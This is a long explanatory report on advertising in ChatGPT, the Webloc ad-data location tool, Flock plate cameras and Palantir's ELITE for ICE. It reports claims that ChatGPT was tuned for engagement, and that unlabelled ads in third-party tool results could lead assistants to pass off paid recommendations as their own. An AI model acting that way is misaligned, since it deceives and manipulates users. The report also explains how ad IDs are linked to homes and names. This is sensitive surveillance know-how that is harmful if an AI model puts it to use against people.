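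The evidence so far on whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers favours OpenAI. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, and it found that ChatGPT's ads were separate from the answer and below it. Wu and co-authors tested a different design, in which the model writing the answer was instructed to favour the sponsor. But placing ads separately doesn't rule out bias in ChatGPT's answers. To check for it, a researcher could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions on plans with and without ads, before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often the answers recommend that company.

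Ads can also reach an assistant through tools that other companies run, such as a product search. Assistants increasingly use these tools and read the results before they answer. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found signs of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. Of the 6,499 ads they checked, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and almost two-thirds of the links hid where they led. An assistant could therefore present a paid recommendation as its own, even if the company that made the assistant has never sold an ad.

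### How OpenAI's limits have changed

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the ad tests began. She warned in a New York Times essay that advertising could erode the company's principles and expose users to subtle manipulation, as Madhyamam reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift*. OpenAI's policies from the following months provide a first check on her warning.

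| | January and February 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of ads | Below the answer, labelled | Same |
| Advertisers' access to chats | None | Same |
| Basis for choosing an ad | Current conversation in the January plan; past chats added at launch | A plan mentioned in one chat can bring up an ad in an unrelated one |
| Mental health | No ads near the topic | No ads when people discuss their own problems; possible when they ask about mental illness in general |
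| Results advertisers see | Views, clicks and similar totals | Purchases and other conversions as well |
| Wording of ads | Written by the advertiser | OpenAI's system may rewrite it |

The limit on mental health shows how such a change can happen without anyone breaking a promise. In January OpenAI said that during its test it would keep ads away from sensitive topics, including health and mental health. By the autumn it had trained models to distinguish people describing their own illness from those reading about illness in general, and it was willing to consider ads for the second group. The distinction is reasonable for a student writing an essay, but many people ask general questions about depression because they are worried about themselves. A classifier given only the question will sometimes misclassify them.

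Most of these changes make ads easier to match to a person or easier to measure. That supports the first half of the argument against advertising in assistants, that it gives companies a reason to build profiles of their users. ChatGPT would remember earlier conversations even without ads, because users find it helpful, but OpenAI now also earns money from what it remembers. Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice-president, told an advertising conference that knowing what a person is trying to do matters more than knowing who they are. If so, OpenAI can do without the age, address and income that older ad systems collected, but a year's record of what someone was trying to do is also a profile, and probably a more intimate one.

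There is much less evidence outside the laboratory for the second half, that advertising leads an assistant to steer its users. OpenAI has not changed the two promises that matter most for steering, about answers and access to chats. Advertising could still have a less direct effect through training. Even if the ad system never affects an answer, a company that earns money from conversations has a reason to train its assistant to prolong them. The Decoder summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI prioritised engagement metrics when it tuned its models, and points out that ChatGPT often ends replies with several suggestions for what to ask next. Prioritising engagement would be hard to reconcile with the promise not to optimise for time spent, but the report is second-hand, and some users may find the suggestions useful.

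### Free access and the pressure to earn more

OpenAI's best argument for advertising is that most people can't or won't pay for an assistant. Benji Shomair, its vice-president for monetisation, said that the company's mission of bringing advanced AI to everyone "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. More than a billion people use ChatGPT without paying. If OpenAI charged all of them $8 a month, many would presumably lose access, starting with the poorest.

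Advertising does not yet pay for free access to ChatGPT. It brings in about $500 million a quarter, or $2 billion a year, and the quarterly figure is less than a twentieth of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter. Ad revenue would have to grow many times over to fund free use on its own, so critics expect the limits to loosen. Digiday points to older pledges that didn't last. Facebook, for example, settled with US regulators over its privacy promises in 2011, but an outside app later harvested data on up to 87 million people.

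Shomair says that OpenAI already refuses some of its partners' requests, and that it ranks advertisers third, after users' trust and the value users get. OpenAI's finances make that ranking harder to keep. Its total revenue has been flat at an annual rate of about $50 billion since September, below its own projections. 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on Bloomberg, describes a memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to prioritize work that raises revenue soon. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. The memo is about the whole company and contains nothing about relaxing ad rules, but in January OpenAI had promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

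Users who dislike this can go elsewhere, but several of the largest alternatives also carry ads. Google shows them above, below and in some markets inside the AI summaries in its search results, and Microsoft shows them in Copilot, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic has kept ads out of its assistant, Claude, and mocked the idea in commercials during the Super Bowl in February. In one, a therapist interrupts a man's questions about his mother to recommend a dating site. Daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. The commercials may account for much of that increase, but it still suggests that a company can win customers by refusing ads.

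Altman called the commercials dishonest and said that Anthropic makes an expensive product for rich people. He added that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has total users in the United States, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI COO says ads will be ‘an iterative process’*. Anthropic can also refuse advertising more easily because it has not had to support a billion people who pay nothing. Its popular coding tool helped it bring in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, when it had an operating loss of $567 million.

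## Webloc: how advertising data reaches police and intelligence agencies

Meta and OpenAI run their own ad auctions, but many apps send details about their users to outside advertising firms the users have never heard of. Some of this information reaches data brokers, which buy and resell personal data, and some brokers supply companies that sell to governments.

Webloc uses such data to map where phones are and where they have been. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced it in 2020. In 2023 Cobwebs merged with Penlink, a Nebraska company whose older business is software for handling wiretaps. Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a program that searches social media and other websites for information about people. Much of what the public knows about Webloc comes from *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that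 studies digital threats to civil society.

### How a location leaves the phone

Suppose someone at home opens a free weather app that has permission to use the phone's location to forecast the local weather. A surveillance company can get that location in two ways.

One is real-time bidding, an auction for ad space. When the weather app has space for an ad, dozens or hundreds of outside firms receive a description of the phone and its owner in less than a second so that they can bid. Only one firm wins, but the others can also keep the data. An average European's data goes out this way a few hundred times a day. A surveillance company can buy the data from a broker or join the auctions itself, and the industry's checks on who joins are weak. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* reports that Discover-Tech, a firm that used ads to install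 spyware, bid billions of times while it was on lists of approved vendors kept by Google and a trade association.

The other route is tracking code inside the app. Developers often build apps with software development kits, or SDKs, which are ready-made packages of code from other companies. An SDK might display ads, measure how people use the app, or collect data for sale. It may be able to read anything the app can read, including the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, and it can send the data out without an ad auction. One company that supplied the US military through another firm said its SDK collected data from 40 million phones through 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps.

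App developers have a reason to share users' location even if they never sell it directly. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) quotes two technologists at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who say that sharing it can raise the price of an app's ad space.

Webloc's records in 2021 included Wi-Fi names, which ad auctions do not carry, so at least some of its data probably came from SDKs. Citizen Lab could not trace its present suppliers. The documents it obtained show what a record could contain at that time:

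| Part of the record | What it contained | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising ID | A number that identifies the phone to advertisers | Join records from different apps |
| Time and place | The time, coordinates and their precision | Plot the phone's movements |
| Wi-Fi | The network's name and whether the phone was connected | Look for a surname or an employer in the name |
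| IP address | The phone's address on the internet | Estimate the city when GPS is missing |
| Apps | Which apps were on the phone, and when | Guess at religion, health or dating habits |
| Profile | Age, gender, parenthood and interests such as luxury goods | Describe the owner |

### From an advertising ID to a name and a home

The evening record from the weather app gives only one location. It becomes useful because other apps on the same phone, such as a game and a shopping app, can send the same advertising ID, so anyone who holds all the records can link them and trace the phone's movements. A screenshot in one sales document shows data on a man in Abu Dhabi who had 141 apps on his phone. In five days, Webloc had collected 81 GPS positions for him and located him another 110 times from nearby Wi-Fi networks.

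An investigator who already has a phone's ID can look up where it has been. Without an ID, they can draw a boundary around a place, choose a time, and get a list of the phones recorded there. Comparing two places shortens the list. The sheriff of Goliad County, Texas, told the Texas Observer about a search for a driver suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. Police had found a receipt from a shop, and an analyst using Webloc found six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint.

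Identifying a phone's owner takes little more work. Its location on most nights is usually the owner's home, and its location during working days is usually their workplace. Webloc's heat map separates daytime from nighttime locations for this purpose. Once investigators have an address, they can often find a name in other records. Some businesses sell the name directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has said that many firms regularly link advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers.

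Police in Tucson, Arizona, described how this worked in an internal report. They searched for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries. The data led them to the bar where a suspect worked, to his former girlfriend, and to an apartment where the phones repeatedly went after the crimes. Tucson had bought the system for sex-trafficking investigations, with money from a border security fund, but the cases in the report included the theft of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars. Police also used the system to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited.

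### Errors and gaps in the data

The advertising industry admits that much of its location data is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that this doesn't protect someone police are already following, because even if 90% of the data is flawed, police can still track the target if their phone appears in the other 10%. This argument is persuasive for a known suspect, whose movements investigators can check in other ways. Errors matter more when police search for everyone near a crime, because a wrong coordinate can put an innocent person in the results.

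A made-up case shows both the strength and the weakness of such a search. Suppose thieves rob three shops in a city where the data covers 100,000 phones, and 200 of these appear near each shop at the right time. If people moved about at random, the expected number of phones near all three shops would be

100,000 × (200 / 100,000)³ = 0.0008

People don't move at random, so a delivery driver or a police officer answering the calls could easily have been at all three robberies, and their phone would look very suspicious. The thief's phone may not appear at all. If it sends a location every two hours and each robbery takes twenty minutes, the chance of a record during any one robbery is one in six, and during all three it is one in 216. Police can search a longer period around each robbery to find more of the thief's records, but they will also pick up more bystanders.

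### What Citizen Lab found

Penlink and its customers disclose little, so the researchers drew on a leaked sales proposal to El Salvador's police, other product documents from 2021 to 2025, and public records of US contracts. They worked with Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian journalist who had documents and anonymous sources. They also mapped 219 active servers that appeared to run Cobwebs products, and sent 96 freedom-of-information requests to authorities in 14 European countries and to six European Union bodies.

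The confirmed customers range from intelligence services to county police. These are some of them:

| Customer | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Hungarian domestic intelligence | Has used Webloc since at least 2022; the government bought six more licences in March 2026 |
| National Civil Police, El Salvador | Spent $680,000 on Webloc, Tangles and a tool for running fake accounts; used them in 2021 |
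| US Navy and US Army | Bought annual licences in 2021 and 2022 respectively |
| Los Angeles police | Made 136 searches in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, counting Tangles and Webloc together |
| Sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona | Paid about $90,000 over two years; one analyst had used the system only a few times |

The claim that Webloc covers up to 500 million devices comes from the El Salvador proposal, which a reseller wrote in 2021 to win a contract. The figure counts devices seen at least once a month. A single sighting is not enough to work out where someone lives, so the number of people Webloc could follow was probably much smaller. A US contract document from 2023 describes three years of stored history.

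Newer material suggests that Webloc now keeps a shorter history and updates more often. *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen*, an article from the German news site netzpolitik.org, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from November 2026. Bloomberg's reporters saw company documents and interviewed seven current and former employees. They describe 12 months of history and hourly updates. In 2021, updates came every four to 24 hours.

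The freedom-of-information requests produced no confirmed customers. Of 44 British police forces, five said they had no information on Webloc and 39 would neither confirm nor deny having any. The UK Home Office also would neither confirm nor deny having information on Webloc, but it said it did not have products from five rival vendors. Citizen Lab took this difference as a sign that the Home Office had had access to Webloc. That inference is weak on its own, but later reporting confirmed the wider suspicion that European use went beyond Hungary. Mackay (2026), in *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*, lists Austria's interior ministry as a confirmed customer and says Bloomberg found others in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Citizen Lab had already found probable Webloc servers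 in the Netherlands, Mexico and Singapore.

Hungary and El Salvador are troubling customers because spyware has been used against journalists in both countries. The Hungarian government used Pegasus, spyware that takes over phones, against journalists and opposition politicians. In El Salvador, someone used it against at least 22 staff of the news outlet El Faro. In March 2026, while Panyi was working on the Webloc story, the Hungarian government announced espionage charges against him over a different investigation. Citizen Lab did not find a case of either country using Webloc against a journalist, but a tool that shows which phones meet would be well suited to finding a journalist's sources.

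### Penlink's response

In a July statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists, Penlink (2026) said Citizen Lab's report contained significant inaccuracies. It said its data came from providers who obtain users' consent through SDKs and remove sensitive places, and that customers use its products to find kidnapped children, fight trafficking and identify possible terrorist threats. It also said it refuses to work with foreign countries that have a history of disregarding civil liberties, and that it often consults ratings by Freedom House, a US organisation. In an earlier email to Citizen Lab, Penlink (2026) said people in the United States can opt out of the sale of their data. It also told the researchers that Webloc contains only locations tied to device identifiers, without age, gender or interests.

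Some of this may well be true of the current product, since Citizen Lab's most detailed documents are from 2021. Citizen Lab could not check the claim about age and interests, but a Penlink brochure from 2025 advertised "demographic insights". Removing hospitals and schools from the data still leaves the homes and workplaces that identify people. In a case against a data broker that sold to government agencies, the FTC found that people had not really consented. Someone who shares their location to get a weather forecast is unlikely to expect it to reach the police.

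Bloomberg's list of customers includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which is also hard to reconcile with the vetting policy because Freedom House rates both countries "not free". Before publishing its report, Citizen Lab asked Penlink how many devices Webloc covered, which countries used it and what legal basis Penlink had for handling Europeans' data. Penlink replied but did not answer these questions (Citizen Lab, 2026).

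### ICE's purchases

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports immigrants, began buying phone location data in 2019. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on an internal document, that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another agency in the Department of Homeland Security, also used data from the online advertising industry to track phones. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had broken federal law in their use of such data, had not followed their own privacy policies, and lacked adequate rules. ICE said it stopped using the data late that year.

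In September 2025 ICE bought a year of Tangles and Webloc licences for up to $2.3 million. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* reports that an internal ICE legal analysis concluded that staff could search the data without a warrant. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the government needs a warrant to search data it has bought.

Four months later, ICE looked for more suppliers. In a January 2026 request to industry, described in Biometric Update's *ICE seeks industry input on ad tech location data for investigative use*, it asked companies about "Ad Tech compliant and location data services" for criminal, civil and administrative investigations. ICE called this market research and did not promise a contract, but it said selected companies could give live demonstrations. It acknowledged "privacy expectations" but did not say whether it would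 seek warrants, how long it would keep data, or how it would separate Americans' records from other people's. In the advertising business, compliance mostly means following contracts, privacy policies and the industry's own rules, which were not written to restrain the police.

In March 2026, 72 senators and representatives called for an investigation into warrantless purchases of location data by ICE and other agencies. They wanted the inspector general to find out whether ICE had resumed the practice that the 2023 report condemned, according to Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*. ICE had agreed to brief Senator Ron Wyden's office about this on 10 February but cancelled the day before without giving a reason, according to Common Dreams.

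### Why governments buy the data instead of collecting it

Even if ICE spent all of its $2.3 million on Webloc, and Webloc still covered 500 million devices, the agency would be paying less than half a cent per device for the year. If Webloc covered a tenth as many devices, the cost would still be under five cents each. No agency could collect the data itself so cheaply, and the NSA spent billions on its own collection. A county sheriff can get worldwide phone tracking for the price of a few patrol cars because apps and advertising firms have already gathered the records to sell goods, and Penlink can sell access to the same records to many agencies.

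Buying location data also reduces the number of people who can refuse a search. US police who want a person's past movements from a phone company generally need a judge to approve the request and the company's staff to carry it out. With Webloc, an analyst only has to type in a place and a time. The people being tracked could in principle refuse by denying apps access to their location or deleting their phone's advertising ID, but most have no reason to think the police are involved.

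Phone makers and app companies can still limit this surveillance. Apple's restrictions on tracking have reduced the supply of location data, and app companies have repeatedly cut off brokers that sold to surveillance vendors. A government that buys location data from the advertising industry can lose access when a phone maker changes a setting. It also lacks exclusive access to the data. In January 2025, the broker Gravy Analytics disclosed a breach that may have exposed the precise locations of millions of people.

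Lawmakers have had some success too. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces US gun laws, ran 341 Webloc searches, 222 of them tied to active case numbers, according to Biometric Update's *ATF drops AdTech surveillance tool as ICE eyes commercial location data*. In an arson investigation, a prosecutor and a judge questioned the use of the data, and the agency had to get a court order for phone company records instead. A Republican congressman and Wyden, a Democrat, then pressed ATF's director for details. The agency cancelled the contract in June 2026, saying the tool did not meet its needs, according to Associated Press' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026). Hungary's intelligence agencies, by contrast, answer to the prime minister's cabinet office, and no judge oversees what they collect.

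ATF's explanation may also be partly true. Dallas police said their department did not use Webloc widely. The Texas Observer asked 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers about Tangles, and none could point to a court record that mentioned it. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that the software was either a waste of money or something police were hiding from the courts. There is strong evidence that Webloc gives police access to far more people's movements, but little evidence that it helps them solve many crimes.

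### What AI adds

Webloc mainly searches and counts. It finds the phones that were in one place, checks which were also in another, and counts the nights each one spent at each location. Ordinary databases can do all of this. Citizen Lab's long account of Webloc contains no example of the software forecasting where anyone will go. ICE's purchase document, quoted in 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations*, attributes "forensic and predictive analytics" to Penlink's platform, but without such an example or any accuracy figure, "predictive" is best read as marketing.

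Tangles makes more use of AI. It can detect faces in pictures and try to identify them, and it can judge the sentiment of someone's posts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). As a rough guide to what agencies buy, Hungary's March 2026 order included dozens of Tangles licences and almost two dozen for CoAnalyst, a Penlink product that uses generative AI to help with investigations. Fewer than ten licences were for an upgrade called "Full AI", which adds facial recognition, language analysis and automatically written findings.

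AI could make a larger difference by doing the analyst's work. If a phone leaves 12 location records a day and each takes up 30 tokens, a year of its movements would come to about 130,000 tokens. A model at GPT-6 Luna's price could read that for just over a cent. For about $130, an agency could get a written description of the habits of each of the 10,000 people at a protest, while an analyst today might have time for a few dozen. No public record shows Penlink or its customers doing this, but they already have the data and could afford it.

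AI may already be increasing the supply of location data. As at Meta, better prediction makes personal data worth more to advertisers, so app developers can earn more by sharing their users' locations. Police can buy the extra records too, so they benefit from the better prediction without paying for its development.

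## Flock and Palantir: companies whose customers are police and government agencies

Flock Safety and Palantir build surveillance tools directly for the state, whereas Webloc reuses data that apps collected for advertisers. Flock, an Atlanta company that launched in 2017, rents out roadside licence-plate cameras, mostly to police departments but also to businesses and homeowners' associations. Palantir sells software that joins records from separate databases. Its customers include ICE, the US immigration agency, which also bought Webloc.

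### What a Flock camera records

A typical Flock camera sits on a pole with a solar panel and photographs every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. It also records the make, model, colour and details such as stickers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation*. If the plate is on a list of stolen or wanted cars, police get an alert. The other records go into a database that officers can search later.

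Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 communities. Its roughly 120,000 cameras make about 20 billion scans a month, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. That is about 70 scans a month for each of the roughly 290 million registered vehicles in the United States. In an Oklahoma court case, a deputy looked up a woman's car in Flock and another plate-reader system and got more than 50 sightings across several states over about a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Flock cameras and the Fourth Amendment*. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant.

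Officers can also search without a plate number, which is easy because the software labels each picture when it arrives. Flock Safety describes a detective investigating a bank robbery in 2022 who could not read the plate of the robbers' car, so he filtered the records by sticker.

Newer image models can also use embeddings to match pictures to descriptions that nobody thought of in advance, much as OpenAI uses embeddings to match ads to conversations. An officer could search for a van with a ladder on its roof or, in video footage, a person in a red jacket. Flock has not disclosed which models it uses, but the news site 404 Media has reported on how police use its products to track people as well as cars.

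### Why each new customer makes the network worth more

The detective found the robbers' car only after his department began sharing camera access with its neighbours. A police department with 20 cameras can see little of a car's journey through ten towns. Flock's nationwide search covers more than 80,000 cameras, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026).

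If every agency shares data with every other, 10 agencies have 90 one-way connections and 20 agencies have 380. Each new customer therefore improves the product for existing customers, and pays for the cameras that supply the extra data. Flock Safety has advertised this effect, claiming that 20 more customers within 50 kilometres raise an agency's clearance rate by 1%. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by making an arrest.

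Flock earns money from its cameras every year. Midland, Texas, had 71 of them and would have paid $225,500 for the second year of its contract, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Midland becomes latest Texas city to end Flock camera contract*. That is about $3,200 per camera. If all 120,000 of Flock's cameras brought in as much, the company would take in about $380 million a year. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026. That is about 22 times this rough revenue estimate, so investors must have expected many more cameras or new products. Drones are now Flock's fastest-growing product line.

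### How Palantir joins government records

Government agencies collect records for different purposes and usually keep them separate. Suppose an immigration file lists Ana M. Silva, born on 4 May 1988, with an address from 2019. A health insurance record lists an Ana Silva with the same date of birth at a newer address, and a car is registered to an A. Silva there. Software can compare the names, dates and addresses, estimate how likely the three records are to describe the same woman, and merge them into a profile. An immigration officer can then see her current address and which car she has, although she gave the address to get health care. If the software merges the wrong records, her profile may show another person's criminal conviction.

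ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to find people it may want to deport. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that ELITE puts these people on a map, opens a file on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. The score measures only how likely the person is to live there, so a high score is not evidence that ICE is allowed to deport them. Officers have also used the tool to find "target rich" areas where many people of interest to ICE may live.

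The user guide lists about a dozen sources, including criminal, court and immigration records, and some of the data is about US citizens (La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026)). Some addresses reportedly come from the health department that runs Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In August, Cox's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (2026) reported that ICE also planned to buy data from the broker LexisNexis to put into a Palantir system.

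The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, says that ELITE produces "normalized address data" and is not a principal basis for legally significant decisions. This description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of AI systems, which face stricter oversight. The description is hard to accept if the tool helps decide which neighbourhoods officers visit.

### From one contract to the next

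In June 2026 ICE gave Palantir an order worth about $45.8 million to modernise the case-management system its investigators use. ICE's procurement documents, described in Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, call for a single store of case files, reports, photographs and information on people, businesses and vehicles. The store must also connect to systems at the FBI, the Department of Justice, Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Homeland Security's biometric office. ICE has committed about $303 million to three Palantir orders, though it may not have paid all of it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*.

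The next job went to Palantir without a competition. ICE had planned to ask companies in July 2026 to bid on supporting the system that tracks its vetting of visa applicants. It cancelled the competition and decided to move the work to Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, according to an October contracting document described in Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*. Meanwhile, ICE is paying another company $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years. ICE did not explain how it chose Palantir. One likely reason is that Palantir software had been receiving this visa data since at least 2014. A competitor would have to rebuild such connections, so each completed job gives Palantir an advantage in winning the next, even though ICE owns the data.

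ICE also wants to work quickly, and it hired more than 12,000 people in a rushed campaign. A deportation officer told The Intercept that ELITE is one of the first applications new officers receive so that they can start work. Loftus (2026) found in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that some got access before they had passed background checks. The government had also not published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. The department's website links instead to one from 2019, before ICE acquired the tool.

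Such connections can lead border officers to stop someone, as a case in Maine shows. In January 2026 an ICE investigator created records in Palantir's case-management system on eight people who had been observing immigration arrests and whom he considered potential threats. In March border officers stopped one of them, Carlyn Williams, for extra screening as she returned from Canada. The government has acknowledged that the investigator's entry led to the stop. He did not have to persuade anyone at the border that Williams was dangerous.

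ICE has also considered adding much more data to ELITE. By late May 2026, its investigators had obtained 50.6 million voter records from the Department of Justice and 48.4 million from other sources, and had prepared some of them for possible use in ELITE (Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*). Palantir says voter rolls have never been part of ELITE, and the documents do not show that ICE ever transferred the records to it.

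### How much crime the cameras solve

Flock Safety claims that police use its products to solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10% of reported crime in the United States. Its employees did the study behind the 10% figure. Two academics oversaw it, and one of them has since questioned how it was done, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. The claim also has the same weakness as Meta's count of conversions, because police may use a camera in a case they would have solved anyway.

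The best independent evidence is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both criminologists and former police officers. For each of 216 agencies, they compared the change in crime after the month it switched on its first fixed camera with the change at other agencies. They report in City Journal that vehicle thefts fell by about 11% in the following year. Other property crime did not fall at a similar rate, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation. Flock supplied the installation data but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

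The results on solving crimes are weaker. Clearances of vehicle thefts rose by about 16%, but the rise began before departments started using the cameras, probably because some bought them as part of a wider campaign against car theft. The gain is also small in absolute terms, since US police cleared only 8.2% of vehicle thefts in 2023. A 16% increase would bring that to 9.5%, or about one more theft solved out of every 75. Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but they typically recovered them about six hours sooner.

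Even so, an 11% fall in thefts could be worth the money. A town with 200 thefts a year would prevent 22 of them. If it needed 30 cameras at Midland's price, it would pay about $4,400 for each theft prevented, not counting any loss of privacy.

Earlier studies give less support. Two randomised experiments with licence-plate readers mounted on patrol cars found no fall in vehicle theft, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to such research, rates that older technology "ineffective". Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, appeared to get better at solving thefts and robberies after the city installed fixed cameras, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once researchers allowed for differences between cases. Shootings and car thefts fell in Atlantic City, but the city had started another anti-crime programme in the same month as the cameras.

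Critics of Flock also use weak evidence. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* reports that the city's clearance rate for vehicle theft fell from 9.9% in 2021 to 3.9% in 2024, then recovered to 10.2% in 2025. Atlanta had thousands of Flock cameras, but it also had a wave of thefts that exploited a flaw in Kia cars, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the cameras.

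There is no comparable evidence for ELITE. ICE has not published how often ELITE's addresses are right, or how often officers who relied on it stopped the wrong person.

### Misuse and cancelled contracts

In 2026 The Washington Post counted at least 50 police officers accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, many of them to follow wives, former girlfriends and other women. A police chief in a small Georgia town looked up his ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times. Holt (2026), in *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*, reports nearly 300 known cases of misuse or error. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for limits on plate readers, has documented at least 31 innocent drivers whom police stopped because of errors involving plate readers, some of them at gunpoint. The camera misread the plate in only about a third of these cases, and in most of the others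 a person entered or interpreted something wrongly.

Other uses of the network were deliberate police work. In 2025 a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. An Illinois audit the same year found that Flock data had been shared with ICE, which state law forbids. The risk of such searches is uneven because some places have more cameras than others. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) found that the cameras in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia were concentrated in mainly Black and high-poverty neighbourhoods.

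Many cities responded by ending their contracts with Flock. Secure Justice, a campaign group, counted 90 cities and counties that did so in August 2026 (TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026)), and by December about 300 governments had dropped Flock during the year. Some had practical reasons, such as in Taylor, Texas, where police found their eight cameras of little use in solving crime and were unhappy with Flock's data security, according to FOX 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety*. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras after Flock failed to answer the city's cancellation for more than a week.

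In October, 18% of Flock's roughly 1,600 employees left voluntarily, and in December the company announced that it would lay off another 28%. Its founders told staff that they hear every day from a crime victim who is grateful for the product. In August, Flock had advised customers to keep plate data for seven days instead of 30 and required police to use a tool that flags unusual searches. It also plans to require a case code for most searches, according to Police1's *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse*. Keeping data for less time would probably help most, because officers cannot misuse deleted records. With seven days of data, a search for the Oklahoma driver, who was recorded 50 times a month, would return about a dozen sightings.

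Plate reading continues despite the cancellations. The three hundred governments that cancelled are about 5% of the communities Flock has served. In Columbia, Missouri, the council voted 5 to 2 in November not to renew its Flock contract, but the mayor wants to look for another supplier with stronger privacy safeguards, according to KBIA's *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

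### Whether access logs limit abuse

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that well-designed software protects people from the state. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, he wrote that detailed permissions ensure that officials "can see only what ought to be seen", and that audit logs catch those who abuse their access. He has a point, since there is no such record of who has read a paper file. Flock's search logs have helped expose misuse, and its flagging tool led one Georgia department to fire five officers.

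However, a search log is useful only if the entries are informative and somebody independent reads them. In one Missouri city, officers gave a single word as the reason for 85% of their Flock searches, and tied fewer than 3% to a criminal case. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate readers. He had allegedly run 20 improper searches himself and labelled them "test" or "training". Mourtgos and Adams recommend mandatory outside audits, which the FBI already imposes on users of its databases.

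Logs help even less when the agency itself approves of the search. ICE decides what its officers should see, and Palantir's permissions enforce that decision. If ICE did add voter records to ELITE, even a complete and accurate log would list thousands of searches of those records as authorised.

### Can design make a democracy's tools authoritarian?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) argues that the way people design and run an AI system can enable authoritarian practices under any type of government. It compares six systems at ten stages, from the original idea to present use, and looks for features that weaken accountability, expand the use of force or single out minorities. Palantir is not among the six.

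| System | Country | Purpose | Status the authors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Reading licence plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagging possible welfare fraud | Amsterdam dropped it after bias tests |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommending people as military targets in Gaza | Reportedly no longer in use |
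| IJOP | China | Policing Uyghurs in Xinjiang | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Metro payment by face, also used to detain protesters | Expanding |

The researchers expected the harmful features to differ by type of government, but found no clear pattern. Moscow's metro system and Xinjiang's police platform both draw on records that officials collected for other purposes, as does ELITE if it takes addresses from Medicaid. Users of Flock in the United States and Lavender in Israel got around safeguards that depended on their diligence. Flock's users typed vague reasons for their searches, and Lavender's analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target.

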